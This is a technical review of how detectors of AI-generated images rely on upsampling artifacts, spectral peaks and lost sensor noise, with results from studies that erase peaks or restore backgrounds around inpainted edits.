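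In a single image, the power of random noise at any one frequency typically varies by about as much as its mean. Averaging the spectra of 1,000 independent images reduces this variation to about 3% of the mean. A peak that raises the power by 20% would be lost in a single image, but in the average it would be more than six times the remaining variation. An average spectrum can therefore reveal a mark that is too weak for a detector to find in one image.

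*Beyond Spectral Peaks* (Mandelli, Vila-Portela et al., 2025) states that peaks usually correspond to patterns that repeat every 4, 8 or 16 pixels. It cites Bammey's Synthbuster, a detector that uses information about these peaks. The paper's own average spectra show strong peaks for Stable Diffusion 3.5, the commercial generator Flux 1.1 Pro and OpenAI's DALL·E 3, arranged differently in each.

They also tested whether the peaks are strong enough to identify individual images as generated. Their simple detector filters out an image's coarse content and averages the spectrum's strength at regularly spaced points, either multiples of 1/8 or multiples of 1/16 cycle per pixel in both directions. It is not trained on generated images. They set its threshold to give 5% false alarms on a separate set of real images, then applied it to uncompressed pictures averaging about 1024 by 1024 pixels.

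| Generator | Caught using multiples of 1/8 | Caught using multiples of 1/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Leonardo AI | 100% | 100% |
| Midjourney | 100% | 99.7% |
| DALL·E 3 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| Flux.1 | 64.4% | 51.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 59.4% | 97.4% |
| SDXL | 53.6% | 33.4% |
| Starry AI | 30.4% | 23.3% |

Even the lowest rates are well above the 5% expected from random scores. The strength of the peaks varies widely, even between two versions of Flux. The large increase for Stable Diffusion 3.5 in the last column suggests that much of its pattern repeats every 16 pixels. This may be because its diffusion network processes the code in two-by-two blocks, each of which covers 16 by 16 pixels in the picture.

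Mandelli and colleagues also copied photographs by passing them through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 3.5. The copies still had peaks, though these were less visible than in fully generated images. The autoencoder alone can therefore leave peaks.

### Lost sensor noise

Camera sensors add random noise, so two photographs of the same motionless scene differ slightly at every pixel. An autoencoder's code is much smaller than the image and has little room to store this variation. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, by Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, explains what happens to these differences.

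The argument is based on two assumptions, that a photograph x is the sum of a scene s and sensor noise n, and that training minimises the squared difference between x and its copy. Many slightly different photographs can share a code z. The decoder produces only one output for each code, and the output with the smallest average squared error is the average of those photographs, written E[x | z]. If a pixel has the values 97, 98, 101 and 104 in four equally likely photographs, the best output is 100, and the individual deviations are lost.

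A standard result, the law of total variance, divides the variation among photographs into two parts:

Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)]

The term Var(E[x | z]) is the variation that remains in the decoder's output, and E[Var(x | z)] is the variation among photographs that share a code, which the output loses. Neither term can be negative, so the output cannot vary more than the originals. The same reasoning applies to each frequency, so an ideal decoder of this kind never increases the average power at any frequency.

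To conclude that the lost part is sensor noise, the paper must also assume that the code captures the scene and is approximately independent of the noise. The loss then matters most at high frequencies, where scenes have little power. For example, if the noise has a power of 25 at every frequency, the copy keeps 99.8% of the total power at a low frequency where the scene has a power of 10,000, but only 29% at a high frequency where the scene has a power of 10.

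The paper describes the independence assumption as empirically motivated, not guaranteed. The assumption about training is also a simplification, because modern autoencoders usually combine squared error with a measure of perceived similarity and a discriminator, which can push the decoder to add realistic-looking texture. The paper argues that noise still disappears, because the measure of perceived similarity largely ignores it and an eightfold reduction in width and height leaves little room for it in the code. But added texture can replace the power lost with the noise, so a copy may have as much high-frequency power as the original photograph, or more. This could explain why LDM had an excess at the highest frequencies in Ricker and colleagues' measurements.

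Camera fingerprints provide more direct evidence that the original noise is lost. Some pixels in a sensor are always slightly more sensitive than others, and forensic examiners use this fixed pattern to link a photograph to a camera. Nebioglu and colleagues found that latent-diffusion inpainting destroyed the match to the camera's pattern. They also found that the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL and FLUX.1 made larger errors on pictures with more high-frequency content, with a correlation of about 0.94 for each autoencoder.

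To separate the autoencoder's effect from the diffusion process's, they examined the unedited areas of inpainted pictures, where the content should not have changed. Encoding and decoding alone moved the spectrum of these areas a distance of 17.9 from the original. Adding the diffusion process, with the code for these areas held fixed, raised the distance to 18.2, and the full inpainting procedure raised it to 18.4. The autoencoder alone reproduced 97.3% of the full procedure's shift.

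This is strong evidence that the decoder trace in unedited areas has little to do with diffusion. It does not show that lost noise makes up 97.3% of the shift, because the spectra of the inpainted pictures also had grid-like bright spots, and the measured distance may include those peaks. The figure also does not apply to the repainted areas, where the diffusion process supplies new content.

The distinction matters when researchers alter an image to test a detector. Peaks occupy a few predictable points in the spectrum, so researchers can suppress them by setting those points to zero. This does not bring back the sensor noise, which was spread over a wide range of frequencies. Adding artificial grain can restore the missing power, but it leaves the peaks in place.

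### What measurements exist for newer generators

Developers have recently returned to pixel-space diffusion for large pictures, partly to avoid the limits of autoencoders. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*, measured two such models, DeCo and PixelGen, and found that both still produce too little fine detail. They fitted a power law to the average spectral curve of 30,000 images. Spectral power fell with frequency with an exponent of 2.19 in real photographs and 2.59 in DeCo's images. Over an eightfold increase in frequency, it would therefore fall by a factor of about 95 in the photographs and about 218 in DeCo's images.

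Lin and colleagues then continued training DeCo with a discriminator added to its usual objective, which brought the exponent to 2.24. In PixelGen, the same method raised the share of power above 1/4 cycle per pixel from 3.9% to 6.4%. Better training can remove much of the shortfall, so it isn't inherent in pixel-space diffusion. But these curves average over all directions, which blurs isolated peaks, so they can't show whether the discriminator also introduced a grid, as Ricker and colleagues suspect happened in LDM.

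The method gave no comparable improvement in two latent diffusion models and added almost no high-frequency power to their decoded images. When Lin and colleagues made small changes to the latent code of one model, PixArt-α, the high-frequency response after decoding was 3.5 to 11 times weaker than in pixel space. Training the diffusion process better may therefore restore little detail if the decoder stays the same. Newer autoencoders may lose less detail. In Nebioglu and colleagues' comparison, a measure of the change left in unedited areas fell from 2.41 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 1.63 for FLUX.1, whose latent code has 16 numbers at each position instead of four.

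Autoregressive generators predict each piece of an image's code from the earlier pieces, then use a decoder to turn the code into pixels. Corvi and colleagues found similar periodic artifacts in two early examples, Taming Transformers and DALL·E Mini, which share an architecture. Li and colleagues studied a recent example, Infinity, and measured the broad upturn at the extreme end of the spectrum that they also found in GANs and diffusion models. Across the generators they studied, total high-frequency power could be higher or lower than in photographs, so the upturn does not simply reflect too much or too little detail. They too averaged over all directions, so their result does not establish whether Infinity leaves spectral peaks.

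The marks left by the newest generators are even harder to classify. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected images from 26 open and closed generators, 14 from 2025 and 12 from 2026. Their detector, which uses spectral information, reached 88.5% accuracy after training on a small part of the collection. But they re-encoded every image as a JPEG, which can add its own eight-pixel grid. They also shrank each 256-pixel crop to 128 pixels before computing its spectrum, which discards the upper half of the frequency range. The accuracy shows that these generators leave some kind of mark, but not whether their original images contain peaks, lack fine detail or both.

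## How do detectors come to use upsampling marks?

Some detectors use upsampling marks because their designers convert each image into a form that exposes the marks, such as a spectrum. Others are ordinary image classifiers that receive labelled pictures and learn whatever separates real images from generated ones. A designer who chooses a spectrum as input intends the network to use the marks, although it may use something else in the spectrum. With an ordinary classifier, researchers have to run experiments to infer which cue it uses.

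### Detectors that take a spectrum as input

Zhang and colleagues built a detector based on their finding that zero insertion copies the spectrum. It takes a 224 by 224 pixel square from an image and computes a Fourier transform separately for the red, green and blue channels. It keeps the strength of each frequency and discards the phase, which records where the crests of each wave fall. It then takes the logarithm of the strengths and rescales the results to run from −1 to 1. The three resulting maps go to ResNet-34, an image classifier already trained to recognise objects, which is trained further to label the maps as coming from real or generated images.

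Discarding the phase makes the choice of crop hardly matter, because moving a stripe pattern sideways changes only its phase. The logarithm keeps the strongest frequencies from hiding the peaks. In the earlier example of a mid-grey picture with faint stripes (about 0.64 levels either side of the average), the peak was about 42,000, the grain about 1,300 and the zero-frequency value about 8.4 million. Scaling these values directly, with the grain at −1 and the zero frequency at 1, puts the peak at −0.99, almost level with the grain. Taking logarithms first puts it at about −0.2.

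The test images came from CycleGAN, which converts one kind of picture into another, such as zebras into horses or photographs into paintings. Zhang and colleagues sorted them into 14 categories and trained detectors on horses alone. Average accuracy over all 14 categories was 81.2% for detectors trained on pixels and 92.9% for those trained on spectra. Some of the largest gains were on subjects unlike horses, with accuracy rising from 70.6% to 99.8% on oranges and from 61.5% to 96.3% on Japanese prints. Detectors trained on spectra reached only 50.0% on satellite maps, whose small, regular buildings give them an unusual, tilted spectrum.

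Spectrum detectors performed poorly when trained on photographs that had already been heavily compressed. Those trained on apples, oranges or building façades averaged 57.1%, 52.7% and 66.4% accuracy, respectively. Because the test sets were unbalanced, labelling every image as generated would have averaged 55.9%. Zhang and colleagues point out that these photographs contain little high-frequency content. A detector trained on them therefore gets few examples of fine detail in sharp photographs. The spectrum detector trained on horses still scored at least 98.6% when tested on the same categories.

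Training this detector still required images from the generator it was meant to detect. To avoid that, Zhang and colleagues built AutoGAN, a network with the same general structure as CycleGAN's generator that learns to reproduce photographs instead of converting them. Its training objective combines a discriminator's score with the absolute pixel difference between the photograph and its copy. The copy looks almost the same as the photograph but has passed through the upsampling layers, so it carries their marks. The detector then learns to separate photographs from their copies, an early form of training on autoencoder copies.

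When trained on horse photographs and AutoGAN's copies of them, with no CycleGAN images, the spectrum detector averaged 94.0%, slightly more than when trained on actual CycleGAN images of horses. A pixel detector trained on the same copies scored 65.3%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the difference in image quality between AutoGAN and CycleGAN. The spectrum detector's score also varied with the training images, from 58.0% with Monet paintings to 72.4% with winter landscapes and 92.3% with 4,000 varied photographs from the COCO collection.

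Zhang and colleagues also replaced the transposed convolutions in CycleGAN with nearest-neighbour scaling and retrained it. A detector trained on images from the transposed-convolution version was 93.1% accurate on that version's images but only 54.0% accurate on the new version's. Training on both kinds of image raised accuracy to 93.4% and 96.5% respectively. The two versions differed in their upsampling step, so the first detector had evidently learned marks specific to that step. AutoGAN removes the need for images from the target generator, but its user therefore still has to know roughly how that generator upsamples.

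Frank and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which is also part of JPEG compression. For a row of N pixels I(0), …, I(N−1), it computes

D(k) = w(k) · Σ I(x) · cos[(π/N) · (x + ½) · k], for k = 0, …, N−1,

where w(k) is a fixed scaling factor. Each D(k) is a single number that measures how much a cosine wave with k half-cycles across the row contributes to it. For an image, the transform runs along the columns and then along the rows. Frank and colleagues took logarithms and adjusted each frequency to have an average of zero and a standard spread, so that the detector receives how unusual each strength is.

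A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds the results. On StyleGAN faces at 1024 by 1024 pixels, one was 75.78% accurate from pixels and 100% accurate from frequencies. From pixels, such a classifier can detect a pattern only if its light and dark parts fall in the same places in every image, because otherwise the contributions cancel. Regular stripes, however, give their frequency a high strength wherever they fall in the image. In related tests by Frank and colleagues on bedroom images, the largest weights formed a grid, which supports the view that the classifier used upsampling marks.

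### Differences between neighbouring pixels

In *Rethinking the Up-Sampling Operations in CNN-based Generative Network for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for upsampling marks in small blocks of pixels instead of the whole spectrum. Nearest-neighbour scaling turns a single value of 10 into a 2 by 2 block of 10s, so subtracting the top-left value from every pixel leaves four zeros. In a photograph, texture and sensor noise make the four pixels differ irregularly.

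A generator applies further convolutions after upsampling, so the finished pixels in a block are no longer equal, but they stay related. Let L, a and R be neighbouring values in one row of the small grid. Scaling gives L, L, a, a, R, R. A convolution with weights u, v and w then turns the two copies of a into

- first pixel: u·L + v·a + w·a
- second pixel: u·a + v·a + w·R

The two pixels that came from a differ by u·(a − L) + w·(R − a). The step from the second of them to the next pixel, which came from R, is v·(R − a). If L, a and R are 8, 10 and 14, and the weights u, v and w are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the three pixels are 9.6, 10.8 and 13.2. Steps within a block and steps between blocks therefore follow different formulas, with the same weights across the whole picture. The same happens down the columns, which links all four pixels of a block.

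Tan and colleagues built a detector that divides an image into 2 by 2 blocks, subtracts the top-left pixel from each pixel in its block and passes the differences to a small neural network. For example, a block with values of 0.93, 1.01, 0.89 and 0.91 becomes 0, 0.08, −0.04 and −0.02. They trained the network on ProGAN pictures of cars, cats, chairs and horses. The detector averaged 92.5% accuracy on eight older test sets, mostly of GAN images, and 95.3% on images from eight diffusion models. In the same comparison, Frank and colleagues' method averaged 78.9% and 46.0%.

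These scores don't establish that the detector uses upsampling marks, and some of the paper's other results count against a simple version of that explanation. Using blocks of 3 by 3 pixels, which do not line up with a grid that has doubled in size, lowered accuracy on the eight older sets only to 89.4%. With the second pixel of each block as the reference, the larger blocks did better, at 90.1% against 87.5%. The detector was also 99.8% accurate on one set of images from DDPM, a pixel-space model whose images have almost no visible grid in their spectra but too little fine detail. Subtracting neighbouring pixels removes coarse content and keeps fine detail, so it would also expose that lack of fine detail.

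Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Look Closer* that relationships between neighbouring pixels are not a universal sign that an image was generated. Photographs also have dependencies between nearby pixels, and camera processing, compression and resizing affect both photographs and generated images.

### A classifier that received only pixels

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, tested whether a detector trained on one generator could recognise images from others. They found that an ordinary classifier transferred to new generators surprisingly well without any special input. All the generators they tested used convolutional neural networks (CNNs).

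They used 20 ProGAN models, each trained on a different category of photograph. For each model, they collected 18,000 generated images and 18,000 real ones, for a total of 720,000 images. The detector was ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-34 that was also pretrained on ImageNet.

Wang and colleagues also altered the training images at random, a practice called augmentation. In one version, they blurred each image with 50% probability and then compressed it as a JPEG with 50% probability. The blur was up to three pixels wide, and the JPEG quality ranged from 30 to 100. They applied these changes to both real and generated images so that neither blur nor compression indicated the class.

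The test covered eleven generators, including ProGAN itself. The measure was average precision, which does not depend on a threshold. It ranks all images by score, finds for each generated image the share of generated images among those ranked at or above it, and averages these shares. Perfect ranking gives 100%, and random scores on a balanced set give about 50%.

| Test images | Average precision without augmentation | With blur and JPEG |
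|---|---|---|
| ProGAN (the training generator) | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| StyleGAN | 96.3% | 98.5% |
| BigGAN | 72.2% | 88.2% |
| CycleGAN | 84.0% | 96.8% |
| StarGAN | 100.0% | 95.4% |
| GauGAN | 67.0% | 98.1% |
| CRN (scenes from layout maps) | 93.5% | 98.9% |
| IMLE (scenes from layout maps) | 90.3% | 99.5% |
| SITD (brightened dark photographs) | 96.2% | 92.7% |
| SAN (enlarged photographs) | 93.6% | 63.9% |
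| Face swaps | 98.2% | 66.3% |

Even without augmentation, the detector ranked images from most of the ten unseen generators well. Augmentation greatly improved its performance on GauGAN, BigGAN and CycleGAN but badly hurt it on SAN and the face swaps. SAN only adds fine detail to an existing photograph, so a detector that has learned not to rely on fine detail probably has little to use.

Blurring the training images can help a detector by preventing it from depending only on the finest stripes. A Gaussian blur with a width of one pixel leaves less than 1% of the strength of stripes that repeat every two pixels, 29% for those that repeat every four and 73% for those that repeat every eight. The detector therefore has to learn cues that survive the blur, which may be more widely spaced stripes or something unrelated to upsampling.

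Frank and Holz (2021), in *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, rebuilt the detector from scratch and confirmed the main trends. They wrote to the original paper's first author about the augmentations, and both sides agreed it was hard to say exactly why the augmentations help.

ProGAN was also an unusually good choice of training generator. Frank and Holz trained one detector on ProGAN cats and horses and another on StyleGAN2 cats and horses, both with blur and JPEG compression. Mean average precision was 87.6% for the ProGAN detector and 74.2% for the StyleGAN2 detector. On CycleGAN images, the scores were 89.1% and 57.0%. They suspect that ProGAN has more in common with the other generators in the test because it is older.

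A detector can also be good at ranking generated images above real ones but still miss many of them at a usable threshold. Gragnaniello and colleagues used Wang and colleagues' method as a baseline. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 86.3% of GauGAN images but only 69.0% of StyleGAN2 images and 45.2% of BigGAN images, all at 256 by 256 pixels.

### What the average spectra showed

Wang and colleagues averaged the spectra of images from each generator and found periodic peaks in most of them. They suggested that the generators of the time shared systematic flaws, which would explain why one detector worked on so many of them. Upsampling was an obvious candidate for the shared flaw.

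The spectra show that the peaks existed, but not that the detector used them. ProGAN's average spectrum had few periodic marks, although all the generated images in the detector's training set came from ProGAN. The study also did not remove the peaks from test images to see whether the scores fell. But a detector may still use an upsampling cue when the average spectrum looks clean. The average spectrum of Frank and colleagues' smoothest StyleGAN also looked clean, and a linear classifier still relied on a grid of frequencies to detect its images.

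The first layer of ResNet-50 halves the width and height of its input, which loses some of the finest detail. When Gragnaniello and colleagues removed this reduction and retrained the network on ProGAN, the detection rate at 5% false alarms rose by about 14 points on average, and from 45.2% to 92.0% on BigGAN. Much of the useful evidence must therefore lie in fine detail. This evidence could be upsampling marks or other small-scale differences, such as missing noise.

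For a more direct comparison, Frank and Holz trained a ResNet-50 on cosine frequencies instead of pixels. With blur and JPEG augmentation, mean average precision was 82.4% from frequencies and 90.0% from pixels. On CycleGAN images, it was 54.4% from frequencies and 92.7% from pixels. Using frequencies exposes peaks common to all the generators, so it should have helped if those peaks had been the main cue.

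Zhang and colleagues' 14 categories all came from one generator, so their result can look like the opposite of this one without contradicting it. A spectrum helps a detector ignore the subject of a picture, but it probably also makes the training generator's peaks easier to learn than anything that several generators share.

### Why training favours such a cue

A generator that leaves an upsampling pattern leaves it in every image, whatever the image shows. Training adjusts a detector's weights in the direction that most reduces its current errors, so it strongly favors such a common cue from the start.

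Suppose a detector adds up two cues and converts the sum into a probability. A spectral peak appears in every generated image, malformed hands appear in 2% of them, and neither appears in photographs. With the usual training objective, the size of the gradient for a cue's weight is the average, over all training images, of the cue's strength multiplied by the error in the predicted probability. At the start every prediction is 0.5, so the error on each generated image is 0.5. If half the images are generated, the gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the peak and 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.005 for the hands, fifty times smaller.

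The peak's advantage then grows. Once it has raised the detector's prediction for generated images to 0.99, the remaining error is 0.01 and the training signal for using the hands falls to 0.0001. Learning about hands would then reduce the detector's errors very little, even though that cue might work on images from a generator that doesn't produce the peak.

Frank and colleagues showed that the marks are easy to learn once the input exposes them. They trained an existing large network to tell apart real photographs and the output of four GANs. It usually needed about 4,000 training steps with pixels as input but only about 300 with frequencies. They also trained a much smaller network on bedroom images, first with all the training data and then with a fifth of it. Its accuracy fell from 98.95% to 85.82% with pixels, but only from 99.64% to 99.14% with frequencies. These results don't prove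 that a network given pixels would learn the same cue, because it must first learn filters that extract the pattern.

Better evidence on pixel-based detectors comes from varying the number of image categories used in training. Without augmentation, Frank and Holz's detector had a mean average precision of 90.4% after training on two categories of ProGAN image and 89.7% after training on all 20. This is what one would expect if the cue was the same in every image and two categories were enough to teach it. With blur and JPEG augmentation, the score rose from 84.3% with two categories to 93.8% with 20 (or 91.4% in a version closer to Wang and colleagues' procedure). Augmentation may have weakened the easiest cue enough for others to matter.

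### The same detectors on 2026 images

Detectors achieved their high scores of 2019 to 2024 on images from the generators of those years, and researchers can still reproduce many of those scores. In *DetectZoo*, Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues (2026) present a software toolkit that includes the detectors of Wang and colleagues and Tan and colleagues, and they check each implementation against the originally published results. But scores on newer images are much lower.

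Ding and colleagues ran the released versions of both detectors on their collection of real images and images from 26 recent generators. Wang and colleagues' detector recognised 96.2% of the real images but only 9.4% of the generated ones, for an accuracy of 52.8%. Tan and colleagues' detector recognised 98.1% of the real images and 5.4% of the generated ones, for an accuracy of 51.8%. A better threshold would not make either detector reliable, since their average precision was 59.2% and 56.5%. The comparison does not include the detectors of Zhang and colleagues or Frank and colleagues, which had already had trouble with other GANs or with diffusion models.

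JPEG compression may have contributed to the fall, along with the newer generators. Ding and colleagues resaved every image as a JPEG, which can damage fine pixel patterns, and Tan and colleagues' training recipe has no JPEG augmentation. But compression is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues' recipe includes JPEG augmentation and their detector failed almost as badly.

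Retraining on 12,660 images from the new collection raised the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' plain classifier to 84.8% and that of Tan and colleagues' detector, which is designed around upsampling, to 70.5%. The training and test images came from the same 26 generators, so these figures do not measure transfer to unseen ones. They do show that the plain classifier extracted more useful information from recent images, possibly because it receives the whole picture, while the other detector receives only differences within small blocks. The plain classifier is also about 16 times larger, which may account for some of the gap.

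## Do current detectors depend on these marks?

Several current detectors work almost as well after researchers erase the spectral peaks from generated images. But many detectors fail on edited photographs when researchers remove every trace of the decoder outside the edited area. Both results come from interventions, in which researchers change one property of an image and record how a detector's output changes. This tests dependence on that property more directly than an average spectrum does.

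### Erasing the peaks

Mandelli and colleagues erased the peaks from uncompressed images made by eight generators, 1,000 from each, and ran seven published detectors on the results. Their method multiplies an image's Fourier transform by a mask of zeros and ones, then applies an inverse transform to turn the result back into a picture. To erase a pattern that repeats every P pixels, they set the mask to 0 wherever the horizontal and vertical frequencies are both whole-number multiples of 1/P cycle per pixel, except at zero frequency, which they keep to preserve the picture's brightness. The mask is 1 everywhere else.

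The researchers used periods of 8 and 16 pixels. The spectrum of a 1024 by 1024 picture has about a million points. The period-8 mask targets 63 of them, and the period-16 mask targets those 63 plus another 192. Setting only single points to zero left some of the peaks' energy behind, so they set a small disc around each point to zero instead.

Two of the detectors flagged too few of the unaltered images (20.8% and 62.3% on average) for a further fall to mean much. The other five were:

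- Corvi's detector, from *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (2022)
- B-Free, which its designers trained on photographs paired with diffusion-model versions of the same scenes
- an earlier detector from Mandelli's own group
- DE-FAKE
- RINE

| Detector | Generated images flagged before removal | Change after period-8 removal | Change after period-16 removal |
|---|---|---|---|
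| Corvi's detector | 84.6% | −45% | −51% |
| B-Free | 89.0% | −11% | −26% |
| Mandelli group's earlier detector | 99.8% | −1% | −6% |
| DE-FAKE | 92.2% | −2% | −9% |
| RINE | 81.2% | +2% | 0% |

The changes are relative, so a 50% fall would take a detector from flagging 80% of the images to 40%. They exclude any generator whose images the detector originally flagged less than 70% of the time.

Only Corvi's detector lost a large share of its detections on average, and its losses varied greatly between generators. Some of the others also had large losses on individual generators. With the period-16 mask, B-Free flagged 83% fewer Flux.1 images and 49% fewer SDXL images, and the earlier detector from Mandelli's group flagged 47% fewer Midjourney images. DE-FAKE and RINE lost no more than 16% of their detections on any generator.

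The study's linear detector measures only the spectrum's strength at the expected peak positions, so it should fail if the mask works. The next table compares Corvi's detector with the version of the linear detector that measures multiples of 1/8 cycle per pixel. The figures after removal are calculated from the published relative changes.

| Generator | Corvi's detector, before and after period-8 removal | Linear detector, before and after period-8 removal |
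|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 100% → 100% | 98.5% → 5% |
| Starry AI | 100% → 100% | 30.4% → 0% |
| Leonardo AI | 100% → 100% | 100% → 48% |
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 93.2% → 43% | 100% → 81% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 100% → 20% | 59.4% → 0% |
| Midjourney | 84.1% → 12% | 100% → 1% |
| Flux.1 | 72.7% → 1% | 64.4% → 1% |

For DALL·E 3 and Starry AI, the mask almost completely disabled the linear detector but left Corvi's detector unaffected. So even Corvi's detector, which depends most on peaks, must use something else on these images. For Leonardo AI and Flux 1.1 Pro, the linear detector still caught many images, so the mask had not removed all of the periodic evidence. A deep detector's stable score on those two generators is therefore weaker evidence that it can work without peaks.

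The linear detector's results before removal also suggest that some deep detectors leave useful evidence unused. The peaks in Midjourney images were strong enough for its very simple rule to catch every one of those images, while B-Free and RINE, which are much larger networks, flagged 63% and 64%. The comparison is approximate, because the researchers set the linear detector's threshold for 5% false alarms and used a fixed threshold of 0 for the deep detectors.

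### How far the peak test reaches

Mandelli and colleagues suggest that training on compressed images may explain why most detectors do not need the peaks. JPEG compression adds a pattern that repeats every eight pixels to both photographs and generated images. A network trained on both may therefore learn not to rely on such patterns to identify generated images.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because Corvi's detector lost the most even though it was also trained on compressed images. Two later papers that reuse its training recipe, *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (2024) and *Stay-Positive* (2025), list random JPEG compression and blur among the augmentations.

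Other parts of the training method may also favour periodic cues. The network trains on squares of 96 by 96 pixels, which show little of the scene but fit twelve repeats of an eight-pixel pattern along each side. *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* warns against resizing images to fit a network's input, because interpolation can erase the fine traces of generation. A detector designed to preserve those traces is more likely to use them, although nobody has retrained Corvi's detector on larger squares to test this.

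Photographs contain ordinary detail at every frequency, including multiples of 1/16 cycle per pixel, and the mask's widened holes remove some of it along with the peaks. The larger losses with the period-16 mask could therefore come from removing more peaks or from doing more damage to the picture.

A test on autoencoder copies suggests that the mask can itself add a cue. Mandelli and colleagues copied 1,000 photographs with the autoencoders of SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1, then used the mask to erase the peaks from the copies. Corvi's detector flagged 29% fewer copies with the period-8 mask and 41% fewer with the period-16 mask. But B-Free flagged 30% and 43% more, and RINE flagged 34% and 17% more. If erasing the peaks only removed evidence of processing, B-Free and RINE should not have flagged more copies. The study did not apply the mask to untouched photographs, which would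 have shown how often it causes false alarms.

A detector may use spectral peaks even if its detection rate stays the same when they are removed. Suppose a detector starts from a score of −2, adds 3 for spectral peaks and 4 for missing fine detail, and flags any image that scores above 0. A generated image with both marks scores 5. Without the peaks it scores 2, so the detector still flags it and the measured loss is zero. The test therefore shows whether the detector can work without the peaks, but not whether they contribute to its score.

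The researchers used only uncompressed images, because compression, resizing and rotation can leave their own periodic marks. This favours detectors that rely on peaks. Most pictures online are compressed, so peaks probably contribute less to detection there than in this study.

The mask also erases periodic patterns whatever their origin. Corvi and colleagues found that a generator can learn an eight-pixel pattern from JPEG files in its training set, and outsiders usually don't know what is in that set. If a detector performs worse on a commercial generator's images after peak removal, it needed a periodic pattern, but upsampling may not have caused that pattern.

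### Restoring the photograph around an edit

Nebioglu and colleagues tested whether detectors depend on the decoder's traces in general, including the spectral peaks. They used inpainting with latent diffusion models, which decode the whole photograph and so slightly change every pixel, including those outside the area the user marked.

After each edit, the researchers put the original pixels back outside the marked area. If M is 1 inside that area and 0 outside it, the result at each pixel is

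restored image = M · (edited image) + (1 − M) · (original photograph).

This change leaves the model's new content as it was and restores the rest of the picture to the original photograph. A detector that responds to the new content should therefore give a similar result before and after.

The researchers built 30,000 matched sets, each with a photograph, a standard edit and the same edit with a restored background. The photographs show celebrity faces, street scenes, indoor scenes and various everyday subjects. Three latent diffusion models made the edits, and all the images went through the same JPEG compression so that detectors could not use file format to identify the edits. Half of the edits covered no more than about 4% of the picture.

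The accuracy of Corvi's detector fell from 94.2% on standard edits to 55.4% on edits with restored backgrounds. Restoring the background also creates a seam where old and new pixels meet, and this seam could also have lowered accuracy. The researchers therefore made further versions that combined the possible causes in different ways.

| Version | New content from a model | Background passed through the autoencoder | Seam | Flagged by Corvi's detector |
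|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | No | No | No | 1% |
| Autoencoder copy | No | Yes | No | 91% |
| Standard edit with the original pixels put back inside the edited area | No | Yes | Yes | 88% |
| Standard edit | Yes | Yes | No | 89% |
| Edit with restored background | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Edit by RePaint, a pixel-space model | Yes | No | No | 10% |

The detector initially flagged 89% of the images. Replacing all of the model's new content with the original pixels lowered this to 88%, while restoring the background and keeping the new content lowered it to 11%. Both groups of altered images had a seam, so the seam made little difference.

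The autoencoder copies are the clearest case. They contain no AI-generated content, yet Corvi's detector flagged 91% of them as generated. DDA, which its designers trained with autoencoder copies as examples of generated images, flagged 94%. C2P-CLIP flagged 68% and SPAI flagged 61%.

Flagging a copy is correct if the user wants to know whether the picture passed through part of a generator, but it is an error if the user wants to know whether a model created the scene. Mandelli and colleagues warn that moderators may overlook real evidence of harm because a detector has labelled it synthetic.

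### What the detectors could still find

Nebioglu and colleagues also gave detectors only one part of each picture at a time. Corvi's detector was 94.9% accurate when given only the background of standard edits, slightly better than with the full picture. It was about 75% accurate when given only the edited area. It can therefore recognise many edited areas on their own, but it misses most of them when an unaltered photograph surrounds them. Even the 75% accuracy may not come from detecting the invented content, because the edited area also passed through the decoder and carries its trace.

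Two commercial services behaved in the same way on samples of 1,000 images. When the edited images had their backgrounds restored, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 54.8% for Hive Moderation and from 92.6% to 55.5% for Sightengine. Almost all the errors were missed edits, so accuracy near 50% does not mean that the services were labelling images at random. Hive flagged 83.4% of the standard edits and 10.2% of those with restored backgrounds, while Sightengine's rate fell from 86.2% to 12.0%. Both flagged about 1% or fewer of the untouched photographs. A customer who checked only the flagged pictures would find few mistakes and might not notice that the service was missing nearly nine in ten of the edits with restored backgrounds.

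Hive stayed at least 88% accurate when the researchers blurred the standard edits, added a patch of light to them or compressed them further, so general damage to the image does not explain the fall in accuracy.

Across all 16 systems in the study, those that were most accurate on standard edits lost the most accuracy when the original background was restored, with a rank correlation of 0.95. This correlation partly follows from arithmetic, so it is not strong evidence that every successful detector used the same cue. If almost every system ends near 55%, the ones that started highest must fall furthest. The detector of Wang and colleagues, for example, had little room to fall because it was only 50.3% accurate on standard edits, and it was 50.1% accurate with the original background restored.

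Research on edited photographs also suggests that detectors depend on these marks. *TGIF* (2024) distinguished between two common uses of inpainting, edits in which the model regenerates the whole picture and edits in which software splices only the new part into the original. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) extended the collection to newer generators and tested 17 detectors on the fully regenerated pictures. Eleven detectors reached an AUC above 0.8 on edits by Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL or both. The paper states that such detectors consistently fail on spliced edits, but gives no scores for those edits.

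Programs that locate altered areas have the opposite weakness, because they look for places where the fine statistics of a picture change. Mareen and colleagues scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a program misses altered pixels or marks unaltered ones. One program, CAT-Net, averaged 0.87 on spliced edits but 0.04 on fully regenerated ones, where a decoder has processed the whole picture and left no clear boundary. Its score on spliced edits shows that those pictures still contain strong evidence of editing, though a detector that gives one score for the whole image may not use it.

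### B-Free and the size of the edit

B-Free was the detector most robust to the restored backgrounds in the study by Nebioglu and colleagues. Its accuracy fell from 97.4% to 81.1%, while DDA's fell from 97.6% to 58.4%. But the average combines small and large edits, which gave very different results.

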